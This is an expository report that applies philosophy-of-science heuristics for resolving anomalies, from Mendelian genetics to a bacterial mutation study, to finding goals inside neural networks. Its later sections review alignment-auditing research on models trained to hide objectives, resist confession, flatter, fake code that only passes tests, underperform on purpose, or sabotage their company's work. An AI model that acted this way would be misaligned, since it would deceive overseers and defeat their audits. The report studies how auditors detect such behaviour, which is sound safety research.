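The exact size of one anomaly helped early geneticists find the fault behind it. Around 1905, Lucien Cuénot was studying coat colour in mice. In Mendel's theory, a mouse has two copies of each gene and passes one at random to each of its young. Here *Y* is the version that makes a mouse yellow, and *y* is a version that doesn't. When Cuénot mated yellow mice with non-yellow ones, half of the young were yellow, so the yellow parents had to be *Yy*.

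Two *Yy* parents should produce four equally common combinations, *YY*, *Yy*, *yY* and *yy*. The first three contain a *Y*, so there should be three yellow mice for each non-yellow one. The observed ratio was 2:1. *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens* recounts that Cuénot also never bred a *YY* mouse in any of his crosses.

The theory describes a sequence of steps, so one can ask what failure at each step would produce these results. If yellow parents passed on *Y* less than half the time, that would explain only some of them. When both parents are yellow and each passes on *Y* with probability *q*, the share of non-yellow young is (1 − *q*)², which is one third when *q* is about 0.42. But then only 42% of the young from matings with non-yellow mice would be yellow, and Cuénot found half. Some *YY* mice should also have turned up.

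A second possibility is that an egg carrying *Y* cannot join with a sperm carrying *Y*. If such an egg is always fertilised by a *y* sperm instead, all the *Y* eggs and half of the *y* eggs become *Yy*. Yellow mice then make up ½ + ¼ = ¾ of the young. This explains why there are no *YY* mice, but it predicts the ordinary 3:1 ratio.

The remaining step is development. If *YY* embryos form normally and then die, a quarter of the offspring disappear and the rest are two thirds yellow and one third not. This fits both the ratio and the missing *YY* mice. It also makes the new prediction that litters from two yellow parents should be a quarter smaller than litters with one non-yellow parent.

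Castle and Little (1910), in *On a Modified Mendelian Ratio among Yellow Mice*, counted 1,812 young in 325 litters with one non-yellow parent, an average of 5.57 per litter. Litters from two yellow parents were only 15.5% smaller. This was an anomaly for the new hypothesis, because the death of all *YY* embryos, a quarter of the total, should have made those litters 25% smaller. For every 100 *YY* embryos that died, about 38 other young seemed to have taken their place.

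Cuénot had suggested that some would-be *YY* combinations became *Yy* instead. If 38 of every 100 did so, yellow mice would make up 2.38/3.38 of the young, or about 70%, but Castle and Little found no excess over two thirds. They proposed that the deaths leave room for other fertilised eggs to develop, or that a small litter leads the mother to release more eggs the next time. In either case, the extra young would have the same 2:1 ratio of yellow to non-yellow as the others. Castle and Little left both ideas for later experiments.

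Darden and colleagues later used this type of anomaly to test TRANSGENE, a computer program that simulated breeding experiments step by step. The program allowed for a fault before, in or after each step. An early version then tried changes at random. A later version used the difference between the predicted 1:2:1 ratio and the observed 2:1 to work back to the point where the missing class arose, and suggested ways to remove that class. But the program could only change proportions. It could not suggest that the missing animals had died, because its theory of inheritance did not cover how living things disappear.

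### Exceptional cases and changes of theory

According to Metapsychology's review of Darden's 2006 book, *Reasoning in Biological Discoveries*, some anomalies do not threaten a theory. Darden divides those that do require a response into two kinds, based on how widely the resulting change applies. For a special-case anomaly, scientists add a pattern of explanation that applies to only a few cases. A model anomaly turns out to be an example of something normal that the theory had left out, so scientists have to add it to their general account.

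It can be hard to tell at the time which kind an anomaly is. The yellow mice could have been an oddity of one coat colour, but geneticists have since found large sets of genes that organisms need to survive, and death before birth has become a standard explanation for missing offspring. The repair did not change Mendel's account of how genes pass from parent to offspring. *Clarifying Mendelian vs non-Mendelian inheritance* explains that the yellow version of the gene has a dominant effect on colour and a recessive effect on survival, so one copy makes a mouse yellow and two kill it.

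An anomaly can also seem to require a far larger change than it eventually leads to. Darden's *Strategies for Anomaly Resolution in the Case of Adaptive Mutation* (2006) discusses a 1988 claim by Cairns and colleagues about bacteria that seemed to produce more of the mutations they needed. Biologists generally held that mutations arise independently of whether they are useful, and that information does not flow back from proteins to genes. The claim got a lot of attention because a failure of either generalisation would have affected most of biology, but the proposed mechanism that depended on reverse transcriptase was later abandoned.

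Suppose the warehouse robot drives past the charger whenever a forklift is parked nearby. This may be a special case in which a response to forklifts overrides an otherwise general goal. To find out, a researcher can put other large objects there. If a pallet, a ladder and a bin each have the same effect, avoiding obstacles near the charger is a normal part of the robot's behaviour, and an account of its goals has to include it.

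### Four assumptions in Lederberg's laboratory

Darden studied the yellow mice case long after scientists had resolved the anomaly. In the spring of 1994 she watched scientists deal with an anomaly whose solution nobody knew. She spent five months in the laboratory of Joshua Lederberg, who had written the algorithm behind DENDRAL. Cook was on the research staff there.

The group was studying whether a gene mutates more easily while a cell is transcribing it, which means that an enzyme is copying it into RNA. The enzyme separates the two DNA strands as it moves along, and the geneticists thought this open stretch would be more exposed to chemicals that cause mutations.

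They used bacteria with a fault at a known place in a gene for digesting the sugar lactose. A chemical called IPTG switched on transcription of the gene, and another, EMS, caused mutations. A few of these mutations corrected the fault, and the corrected bacteria could grow with lactose as their only food. More of them should have grown with IPTG than without it, but the technician, Raphael Stimphil, found no difference. With a different mutagen and starved bacteria, he got 1.6 times as many corrected bacteria when the gene was switched on as when it was off. He could not make the effect larger, and there was no consistent increase across the versions of the experiment.

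Darden noticed that this anomaly gave the geneticists less guidance than others she had studied. An expected effect was missing, whereas the ratio in the yellow mice pointed to one class of offspring. It was also too early to reject the hypothesis, because the experiment might have been a poor test of it. Lederberg proposed describing the process in at least twice as much detail and considering every way each step could be wrong.

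Cook did this with sentences, listing three pieces of background knowledge: transcription opens DNA, EMS mutates DNA, and IPTG induces transcription. He then added the group's hypothesis that EMS reaches open DNA more easily than closed DNA. Together, the four statements imply that IPTG should increase mutation in the transcribed gene.

He then changed each sentence in three ways. He denied it, substituted something else for one of its terms, or accepted it and inserted a further factor that cancels the expected effect. He borrowed the idea from a 1975 paper by Patrick Suppes and Hermine Warren, who had described psychological defence mechanisms as changes to sentences. In their example, someone who hates his mother may come to think that she hates him. Applied to the bacteria, the three changes gave twelve candidate explanations:

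| Assumption | Deny it | Substitute something else | Insert a further factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription opens DNA | The open stretch lies inside the copying enzyme, which may shield it from EMS | All DNA opens and closes by itself, so both groups were equally exposed | Proteins bind to the open strands and protect them |
| EMS mutates DNA | The conditions were too weak for EMS to have its full effect | Something else causes the mutations | Repair enzymes undo the damage |
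| IPTG induces transcription | Glucose keeps the gene mostly switched off despite the IPTG | Something else induces transcription | EMS interferes with IPTG |
| EMS reaches open DNA more easily | EMS reaches closed DNA more easily | Repair enzymes reach open DNA more easily, or EMS mostly affects DNA that the cell is duplicating | Protective proteins, or an interaction between EMS and IPTG |

Some of these explanations are much better than others. Bacteria that received no EMS showed no mutations, so nothing else was causing them. If EMS reached closed DNA more easily, IPTG should have reduced the number of mutations, but it didn't. Cook could hardly make sense of the idea that something else induces transcription. Repair enzymes and protective proteins each appear twice, so the list has fewer than twelve distinct explanations.

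The glucose explanation looks easiest to pursue. Stimphil's protocol shows that he grew the bacteria in a medium containing glucose, which can keep this gene inactive even when IPTG is present. He could have grown them on a different sugar and measured how much RNA they made from the gene. If IPTG barely raised the amount of RNA in the original experiment, that experiment did not test the hypothesis.

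Cook acknowledges that his method has limits. The list depends on how someone words the model. If he had written that transcription makes DNA more susceptible to mutation, without mentioning that it opens the DNA, the group would not have been tied to the idea of openness. The changes to the sentences are mechanical, but a person has to interpret them. For example, the sentence "something else opens DNA" doesn't contain the idea that base pairs open and close by themselves, although it may prompt a geneticist to think of it.

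Cook also cannot show that the list is complete. He thinks one might come close to covering every possibility within the model, but the third change lets in any factor from outside it, and he has no rule for choosing which factors matter. The suggestion about duplicating DNA, for example, came from David Thaler, another member of the group. He reasoned that if openness matters, DNA that a cell is duplicating should be affected too, perhaps strongly enough to hide any effect of transcription. He also suggested that EMS might alter loose building blocks before the cell adds them to DNA. Cook concedes that neither idea strictly follows from his substitutions, yet both led to long discussions.

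According to Cook, the list covers what the group came up with in several hours of brainstorming. This is encouraging, but he worked out the model during those same discussions, so the match doesn't show that someone with only the four sentences would have found the same candidates. The experiments to choose among the candidates were still unfinished when Darden and Cook published. Their case is therefore good evidence that the method produces testable candidates, but it provides no evidence that one of them is correct.

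The three changes address two of the faults that Craver and Darden list. A scientist who denies a sentence or substitutes a term is treating the schema as incorrect, and one who inserts a factor is treating it as incomplete. None of these changes helps much with a superficial schema. If the only assumption is "the robot wants to recharge", the scientist can deny it, replace recharging with something else or add an exception, but she still won't have a part of the mechanism to look for.

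### An edit that works part of the time

Cook's method can be applied to a goal hypothesis that does more than name a goal. The following example is invented, but it borrows from the maze network, which researchers could redirect in some mazes by editing its cheese-tracking channels. A researcher assumes that certain channels encode the target's position, that the network's policy (its way of choosing moves) takes it toward the encoded position, and that her edit changes only that encoding. If she is right, the network should go to any new position she writes into the channels, but it does so only part of the time.

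Three assumptions and three changes give nine candidates:

| Change | Candidate explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that the channels encode the target's position | They respond to any small bright patch, and the target is usually one | Add other bright objects to the maze and see whether the channels respond |
| Substitute other channels | Channels she didn't edit also encode the position and still show the real target | Remove the real target, after which the edit should work more often |
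| Insert a factor in the encoding | The network also needs a separate signal that a target is present | Remove the real target, after which the edit should work less often |
| Deny that the policy goes to the encoded position | The edit only pushes the network in one direction, which sometimes leads to the right place | Use mazes where the route to the new position starts by leading away from it |
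| Substitute another destination | In some mazes, the policy heads for a corner instead | Compare mazes where the corner and the new position lie the same way with mazes where they lie opposite ways |
| Insert a factor in the policy | The pull of the encoded position weakens with distance | Vary the distance without changing the direction of the corner |
| Deny that the edit changes only the encoding | It also disturbs other information in the channels, such as where the walls are | Write in the position that the target already has, which should change nothing |
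| Substitute a different effect of the edit | The new values are so unusual that later layers don't read them as a position | Copy in values from a run where the target really was there |
| Insert a factor after the edit | Later layers restore the real position | Find out which position the later layers encode after the edit |

The last three explanations concern the experiment, so it makes sense to test them first. If writing in the target's existing position changes where the network goes, the researcher has to improve the edit before she can learn much from its failures.

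Of the others, the first denial is the least informative. Finding that the channels respond to any bright patch would correct her description of what they encode, but would not by itself explain why the edit works in one maze and fails in another. The second and third explanations in the table are much more useful as a pair, because they imply opposite results for the same experiment. Removing the real target should make the edit work better if other channels were conflicting with it, and worse if the network needs a sign that a target exists.

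The explanations also differ in what they imply about goals. If unedited channels hold a second copy of the target's position, the original goal hypothesis still holds, and only the localization was incomplete. If the network heads for a corner in some mazes, it has a second tendency that the hypothesis left out, and the researcher needs to find out what determines which tendency it follows. If the target's pull weakens with distance, the target is still the goal, but the hypothesis should also describe how distance affects the strength of the pursuit.

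"Part of the time" describes this anomaly about as vaguely as "no effect" described the one in Lederberg's laboratory. The researcher can learn more by counting where the failures happen. Suppose the edit works in 60 of 100 mazes, and the corner lies in the same direction as the new position in 50 of the 100. If the corner is competing with the edit, she might find 48 successes in those 50 mazes and 12 in the other 50. If unedited channels cause the failures, and their influence is unrelated to the corner, she should find about 30 successes in each half. The overall success rate is the same in both cases, so reporting only that rate would discard the evidence she needs to tell them apart.

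More than one of the nine candidate explanations may be correct, so a researcher who stops at the first one that passes its test could miss a second fault. The maze network may be such a case, since edits worked less well far from the route to the corner and real cheese worked better than any edit. After each repair, she should check how many of the failures it accounts for. If correcting for the corner explains 25 of the 40 failures, the other 15 are still an anomaly.

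### Components that take over from others

Researchers have followed much the same procedure with an anomaly in a real language model. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Some of its attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the difference in score between the right name and the wrong one should have collapsed, but it fell by only about 5%.

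With the name movers removed, Wang and colleagues measured again which heads directly affected the output, rather than concluding that the name movers were unimportant. Other heads, which had contributed little before, were now copying the right name, and the researchers called them backup name movers. They suspected dropout was the cause. This technique switches off random parts of a network during training, so a network does better if it doesn't depend too much on any one part.

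In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model trained without dropout, and later layers still compensated. This is evidence against dropout as a general explanation for backups, though dropout might still encourage them.

Some of the compensation described as "backup" occurs because a head stops opposing a word, rather than because a reserve part takes over. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word when earlier heads have already favoured copying it. If a researcher removes those earlier heads, the word loses their support, but this head also stops lowering its score, which offsets some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation in one narrow task to this effect.

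Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot between texts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it arose because these models rescale their activations to a standard size before they predict a word. In a simplified version with two numbers, activations of 3 and 4 have a length of 5, and dividing by the length turns the 4 into 0.8. If a researcher removes the 3, the length falls to 4, and the component that produced the 4 now contributes 1.0, a quarter more than before, although its own computation hasn't changed.

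The models in these studies are small by current standards, so the amounts may not carry over to newer ones, but the sequence of repairs is still a useful example. The hypothesis that "something compensates" was superficial at first, much like "a drive to recharge". It became informative when researchers identified the heads, traced what they did and found that several different processes were involved.

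A researcher studying goals can explain any failed ablation by saying that other units took over, whether or not they did. Suppose the robot still drives to the charger after she removes the units she thinks score the outcome. To justify saying that other units took over, she should find those units, show that their contribution changes when she removes the first group, and then remove both groups. If the robot still recharges as reliably as before, she has good reason to doubt that either group was scoring the outcome.

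### Exceptions without end

Inserting a further factor is the most useful of Cook's three changes and the easiest to abuse. He compares it to the qualification problem in artificial intelligence, which arises when programmers try to write everyday knowledge as rules. A rule that all birds fly needs exceptions for penguins, ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings, and the exceptions can eventually overwhelm the rule.

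A goal hypothesis can also accumulate exceptions. Suppose a researcher hypothesises that the robot has the goal of recharging, except when it carries a parcel, when a forklift is near, when the lamp is off or on the first run of the day. Each exception agrees with what the robot did. But if she describes situations with ten yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and with enough exceptions she could fit any behaviour. Her hypothesis would then be a list of responses labelled as a goal, and the robot with only learned responses would satisfy it as well as any other.

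Refusing all exceptions would also be a mistake, since it would have required geneticists to give up Mendel's theory because of the yellow mice. The extra clause about dying embryos was acceptable because it predicted something besides the ratio it was meant to explain. Castle and Little could test it by counting litters, and the result partly supported the clause but showed that it needed more work. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a general version of this standard, in which a change to a theory counts as progress only if it predicts new facts and some of those predictions succeed. Even blaming thieves can meet the standard, because Pearl and Surface could have locked up their hens and counted again.

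The researcher can apply the same standard to the robot. If she thinks that a parcel suppresses the pull of the charger, she should be able to find where information about the parcel reaches the units that score outcomes. Cutting that connection should then make the robot recharge while carrying a parcel. Before testing, she can also decide how many failures on new layouts would make her give up the hypothesis. It helps to allow the rival hypothesis of learned responses the same number of exceptions and see which hypothesis better predicts the robot's behavior on the new layouts.

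Sometimes the exceptions have something in common. The researcher might discover that whenever the robot did not go to the charger, a parcel, a forklift or the low morning sun had kept its camera from detecting the lamp. She could then replace all the exceptions with one description, that the robot drives to the lamp, and test this by moving the lamp to the other end of the warehouse.

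## Tests of whether the heuristics find goals in networks

The lamp explains the warehouse robot's behaviour neatly because whoever invents an example can choose the answer. A fair test needs someone who knows the network's goal and other people who search for it without knowing it. Since 2025, researchers have run tests much like this by training models to have hidden goals or habits and asking others to find them. How far the results count for or against the heuristics depends on what would make the heuristics a usable procedure.

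### Recipe, program or advice

Heuristics cannot guarantee that everyone who follows them gets the same result. They are fallible by definition, and two researchers with different background knowledge will fill the same schema with different candidates. Darden offers her strategies only as advice, which is usable if it makes an expert more likely to succeed. But an expert can easily agree with advice such as "consider alternatives" without doing anything differently.

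Writing heuristics as a program is a stricter test than stating them as advice, because the programmer has to specify every step or the program won't run. Some programs have passed this test by making discoveries, which Bridewell (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, counts as the first and most basic finding of research on computational discovery.

Darden's *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery* (1997) surveyed programs of this kind. MECHEM systematically searched for pathways a chemical reaction could take within constraints that chemists set, and found some that chemists had missed. Peter Karp and colleagues used a large database on the bacterium *E. coli* to predict the metabolic pathways of another bacterium, a method close to automated modular subassembly. Darden thinks such programs help because people tend to settle on one hypothesis before searching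 properly.

Karp also wrote HYPGENE, a program for resolving anomalies. *Hypothesis Formation and Qualitative Reasoning in Molecular Biology* (1989) explains that the program used a "reference experiment", which starts from similar conditions to the anomalous one but has a result that the theory predicts correctly. Comparing the two helped the program generate hypotheses and discard bad ones. Someone studying the maze network could similarly compare a maze where her edit fails with a nearly identical maze where it works.

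The system Darden sketched in 2001 was more general. For neural networks, a researcher could build its simulator fairly easily, since a hypothesis such as "turns toward the location with the highest value" is simple to program. Its library would have few schemas and components for goals. The module that proposes and revises hypotheses was the hardest part to build in 2001, but a researcher could now try using a language model for it.

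People still had to decide how to describe the problem to these programs. Darden and a colleague first represented genes and chromosomes as parts and wholes. The work got much further once she and others represented inheritance as a series of steps, a change no program suggested. Darden also warns that a programmer who wants to reproduce a historical discovery can easily describe the problem in a way that makes the answer trivial or impossible for the program to find. The same could happen with goals. A researcher who gives a program the options "charger", "lamp" and "corner" has done most of the discovery herself, even if the program then picks the lamp.

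### The heuristics as one procedure

The table below combines the heuristics of Darden and of Bechtel and Richardson into a procedure for finding goals in networks. The combination and its stopping conditions are new to this report, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Step | Input | Output | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the behaviour | Records of what the network does, including under unusual conditions | A description that covers what starts, stops and changes the behaviour | It predicts new cases better than the closest rival descriptions |
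| 2. Find the locus of control | The description, and a network, prompt and software that the researcher can change separately | The parts of the system that account for the behaviour | Changing each part in turn has shown which ones make a difference |
| 3. List candidates | The description, schemas for goals, and modules known from other networks | Several goal hypotheses and at least one without a goal, each with roles to fill | Time runs out, or new people and methods stop adding candidates |
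| 4. Divide the network | The roles, and the network's weights and activations | Parts that could fill the roles | The same parts turn up with different tools and random starts |
| 5. Trace the connections | Those parts and the network's output | A chain from represented outcomes to action, with the gaps marked | Every remaining gap has a label and a proposed test |
| 6. Intervene | A part and the role it may fill | The effects of changing it, compared with those of changing other parts | The results in new situations clearly favour one candidate over the others |
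| 7. Repair | Predictions that failed | A revised hypothesis, or a return to an earlier step | The hypothesis beats its rivals on new cases, or needs more exceptions than the researcher allowed in advance |

A researcher need not take the steps in this order. An unexpected feature in step 4 may suggest a candidate missed in step 3, and a failed intervention may show that the description in step 1 was wrong.

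The researcher can use experiments to decide when to stop most steps, but not step 3, listing candidate hypotheses. Experiments can eliminate a hypothesis from her list, but they cannot show that the right one is on it, so she stops when she runs out of time or ideas. Step 3 is therefore the weakest part of the procedure, and it is also the step where people most want help from heuristics of discovery.

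### Teams searching for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues set up the search for a hidden goal as a game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and then to keep this objective secret when people tried to get it to confess. Teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lindsey and colleagues studied the same kind of goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that their company had trained to exploit a reward model's supposed biases.

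Neither these teams nor the researchers who ran the later tests tested Bechtel's or Darden's heuristics. Their results can show whether people find planted goals, and sometimes which clues helped, but not whether people who had read Darden would have done better.

With only four teams, it is also hard to tell which tools or habits explain the differences in their results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) points out that people cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. They also vary in skill, and experts are too scarce to recruit enough for good statistics.

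Anthropic therefore built an agent from a language model to act as the investigator. It could talk to the target model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. The agent starts every run without knowing the answer, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like and give some runs a tool that others lack. In one run, the agent found its first clue in the model's internals and suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then tested this in conversation and confirmed it. In terms of the table, the agent began at step 4, formed a candidate and went back to step 1 to check the behaviour.

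The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, a habit that Darden hoped programs would correct in people. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in another process, the success rate rose to 42%.

That improvement is smaller than it may appear. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* runs would succeed is

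1 − 0.87ⁿ,

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. A system that combined ten independent runs and always recognised the right answer would therefore do much better than 42%. Presumably the runs shared some of the same blind spots, or the combining process sometimes had the right answer in front of it and passed it over. Extra runs help with the first problem only if they search differently, for instance because each one starts from a different schema.

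Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the game. However, Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do better on this target than it would on others.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

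They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then taught the models not to confess, either by training them on evasive answers alone or by also penalising confessions, which worked better. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous but reasonable for testing discovery, because it separates thinking of the right hypothesis from choosing it over the others.

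All versions of the agent could chat with the target. Some could also use one of three unusual ways of getting text from it, which were writing the start of its answer, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue a plain text outside any conversation. In some versions a helper model wrote varied inputs for these techniques and returned all the results. Overall success rates differed a good deal:

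| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model | 30.9% |
| One of the three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
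| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may use their tools better. The rates are therefore not an upper limit on what auditing agents can do.

AuditBench is a good test of forming hypotheses about what a model tends to do, but a poor test of finding goals in the sense of internal structures. It measures whether an agent can name a behaviour, such as trying to make users emotionally attached, without testing whether anything inside the model represents or scores attachment. An agent could get full marks by doing steps 1 and 3 well and skipping the rest. Some of the behaviours, such as becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on, would hardly count as goals even if an agent explained them completely.

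### Reading activations and reading answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change a model's internals. Besides honesty steering, these were steering toward confession, sparse autoencoders, a method that decodes a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the final layer, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

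None of the five did as well overall as the techniques with a helper. On models trained on documents and given only the milder training against confession, the five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools that read internals. Honesty steering did badly enough to pull down their average, and the published figures imply that the other four averaged between 38% and 39%. The three text techniques did no better than plain chat until a helper model operated them, so much of the best tools' advantage came from the helper. A better helper for the internal tools might narrow the gap. But the researchers had already filtered noise from the output of several internal tools, so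 the agent wasn't looking at raw activations.

One case shows how reading a model's internals can help. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On a version trained on documents, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two text techniques that used a helper. The sparse autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government did not reveal the behaviour directly, but they led the agent to ask about AI policy, which it would not otherwise have raised.

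No tool that read internals helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Several of these tools recorded activations on 50 general questions, and probably none of the questions involved an Anthropic researcher. If so, nothing in them would have activated whatever produces the praise. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which supplied the precipitating condition the agent had been missing. A researcher who records activations before she knows what sets a behaviour off can miss its mechanism, which is a reason to do step 1 before step 4.

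The agent also failed in runs where it had the evidence it needed. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports clearly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one among many possibilities.

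Their conclusion is the best reason in this research to care about heuristics of discovery, because it suggests that auditors lack candidate hypotheses more often than they lack data. It does not show that Darden's strategies would supply those hypotheses. An auditor would still have to get from the observation "competitive programming format" to the hypothesis "fakes its solutions", and schema instantiation would help only if the library contained a schema for cheating on tests.

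More evidence can reduce the number of hypotheses an agent considers. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, they tested ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. They more often identified a model that gives in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17), but less often identified one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). Like a schema chosen too early, the reports directed the agents' attention to some possibilities and away from others.

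The results of Anthropic's earlier game and AuditBench seem to conflict on whether access to a model's internals helps auditors. The simplest explanation is that the earlier result came from a single target model, and a tool's usefulness depends heavily on how the target was trained. Some behaviours may also be hard to detect from answers alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to models' answers was not enough for auditors to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. A deliberate wrong answer can look just like a wrong answer from a model that doesn't know the right one.

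### Planted behaviours and behaviours that arise in training

A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant a goal through a short extra round of training on a narrow subject. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that this kind of training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. An agent that compared activations from before and after the extra training could infer the subject of the training much more accurately than one that only questioned the model. If a goal developed gradually during the main training, there may be no earlier version of the model that differs only in lacking the goal.

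In AuditBench, agents' success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. With a helper, having a model continue a plain text revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. The technique probably worked so well because models trained on documents tend to reproduce them. In those runs the agent was in effect reading the training data, which would help little if no document had described the goal.

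Planted behaviours may be harder to find in some respects. The models had been trained to resist questioning, whereas a model whose goal arose by accident might talk about it freely. A goal that training has reinforced for months might also affect far more of what a model does than one planted in a single short round. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the success rate on planted behaviours can't be used to estimate the rate for others. A low rate is better evidence than a high one, because if agents miss most of the planted behaviours on the hardest models, there is little reason to trust them with subtler ones.

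### When there may be nothing to find

The auditors in these games knew that the model had a hidden behaviour. Someone who audits an ordinary model does not know whether it has one, and may find a goal that isn't there. AuditBench cannot measure this kind of error, because each of its 56 models has a planted behaviour.

False alarms matter a great deal if hidden goals are rare. Suppose an audit flags 90% of models that have one and 10% of models that don't. If half of all models have a hidden goal, then 90% of the flagged models really have one. If only 1 in 100 does, the share is

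(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

The audit is equally good in both cases, but in the second case more than nine out of ten alarms are false.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage their own company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed these with two harmless models that had nothing planted in them. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one.

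This is a good result from a small sample. Guessing would get all five right once in 32 tries, or once in ten if the guesser knew there were three saboteurs. The harmless models also behaved oddly enough to raise some suspicion, which made the test harder and more realistic.

Without the human, the automated agent's report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of them. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An average hides the pattern, as does an overall success rate for an edit to the maze network, which is why step 7 requires looking at the individual failures. The models did not hide what they were doing, so the experiment did not test detection of a careful saboteur.

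### Candidates that nobody considers

Anthropic asks of its own audits, "Did our audit catch everything?" It can answer when its researchers have planted the behaviours to be found. One of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. An ordinary model has no known total to compare an audit's findings against.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls a general version of this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when a theory nobody had thought of fitted the same evidence equally well. Liebig's critics could point out that he hadn't looked inside an animal, but they could not list every other way nutrition might work. The heuristics have the same limitation, because a schema generates only the candidates that fit it. Cook, for example, could not show that his list of explanations for the bacteria was complete.

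Ecologists have a partial remedy for a similar problem. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams of auditors could compare their findings in the same way. If one team finds 6 tendencies in a model, the other finds 5, and 3 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Together the teams have found eight, so about two are probably still missing. If the first team had also found all five of the second team's findings, the estimate would be six and nothing would seem to be missing.

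The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every tendency is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. A goal that no person would think of is missing from both lists and doesn't affect their overlap. Two teams with the same schemas would agree and conclude that they had finished. Teams can therefore use the method as a warning that a search is incomplete, but not as assurance that it is complete.

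How serious this is depends on whether people can understand what networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise beyond their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it, but they also point out that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to humans. Even if the conjecture is true and people could understand the right hypothesis once they had it, they might still fail to think of it. Geneticists, for example, easily understood that the missing yellow mice had died as embryos, but the TRANSGENE program could not generate that hypothesis.

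A researcher can look for signs that a hypothesis is missing from her list. If her best hypothesis predicts a network's choices only slightly better than a simple list of responses, or if interventions on the parts it includes account for only a small share of the behaviour, something else probably contributes. These signs are weaker when several circuits fit the same behaviour, because a hypothesis can pass every test that an unlisted one would also have passed.

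### Whether researchers need the philosophy

Williams and colleagues make the most developed case for borrowing from philosophy of science, citing cases where philosophers changed what interpretability researchers did. Early studies of whether language models can introspect measured only the accuracy of the models' self-reports. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model might report accurately by using general knowledge about similar systems. He then worked with interpretability researchers on a better test, which measures whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

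Williams and colleagues also point out that a system can represent the proposition that the house is on fire because it believes this or because it intends to bring it about. Researchers who find activations for "the robot is at the charger" need to know whether they have found a belief, an intention, or neither. Calling the activations a "feature" doesn't specify which. If someone carries the robot away from the charger, a representation of where it is should change, while a representation of where it is going should stay the same and guide it back.

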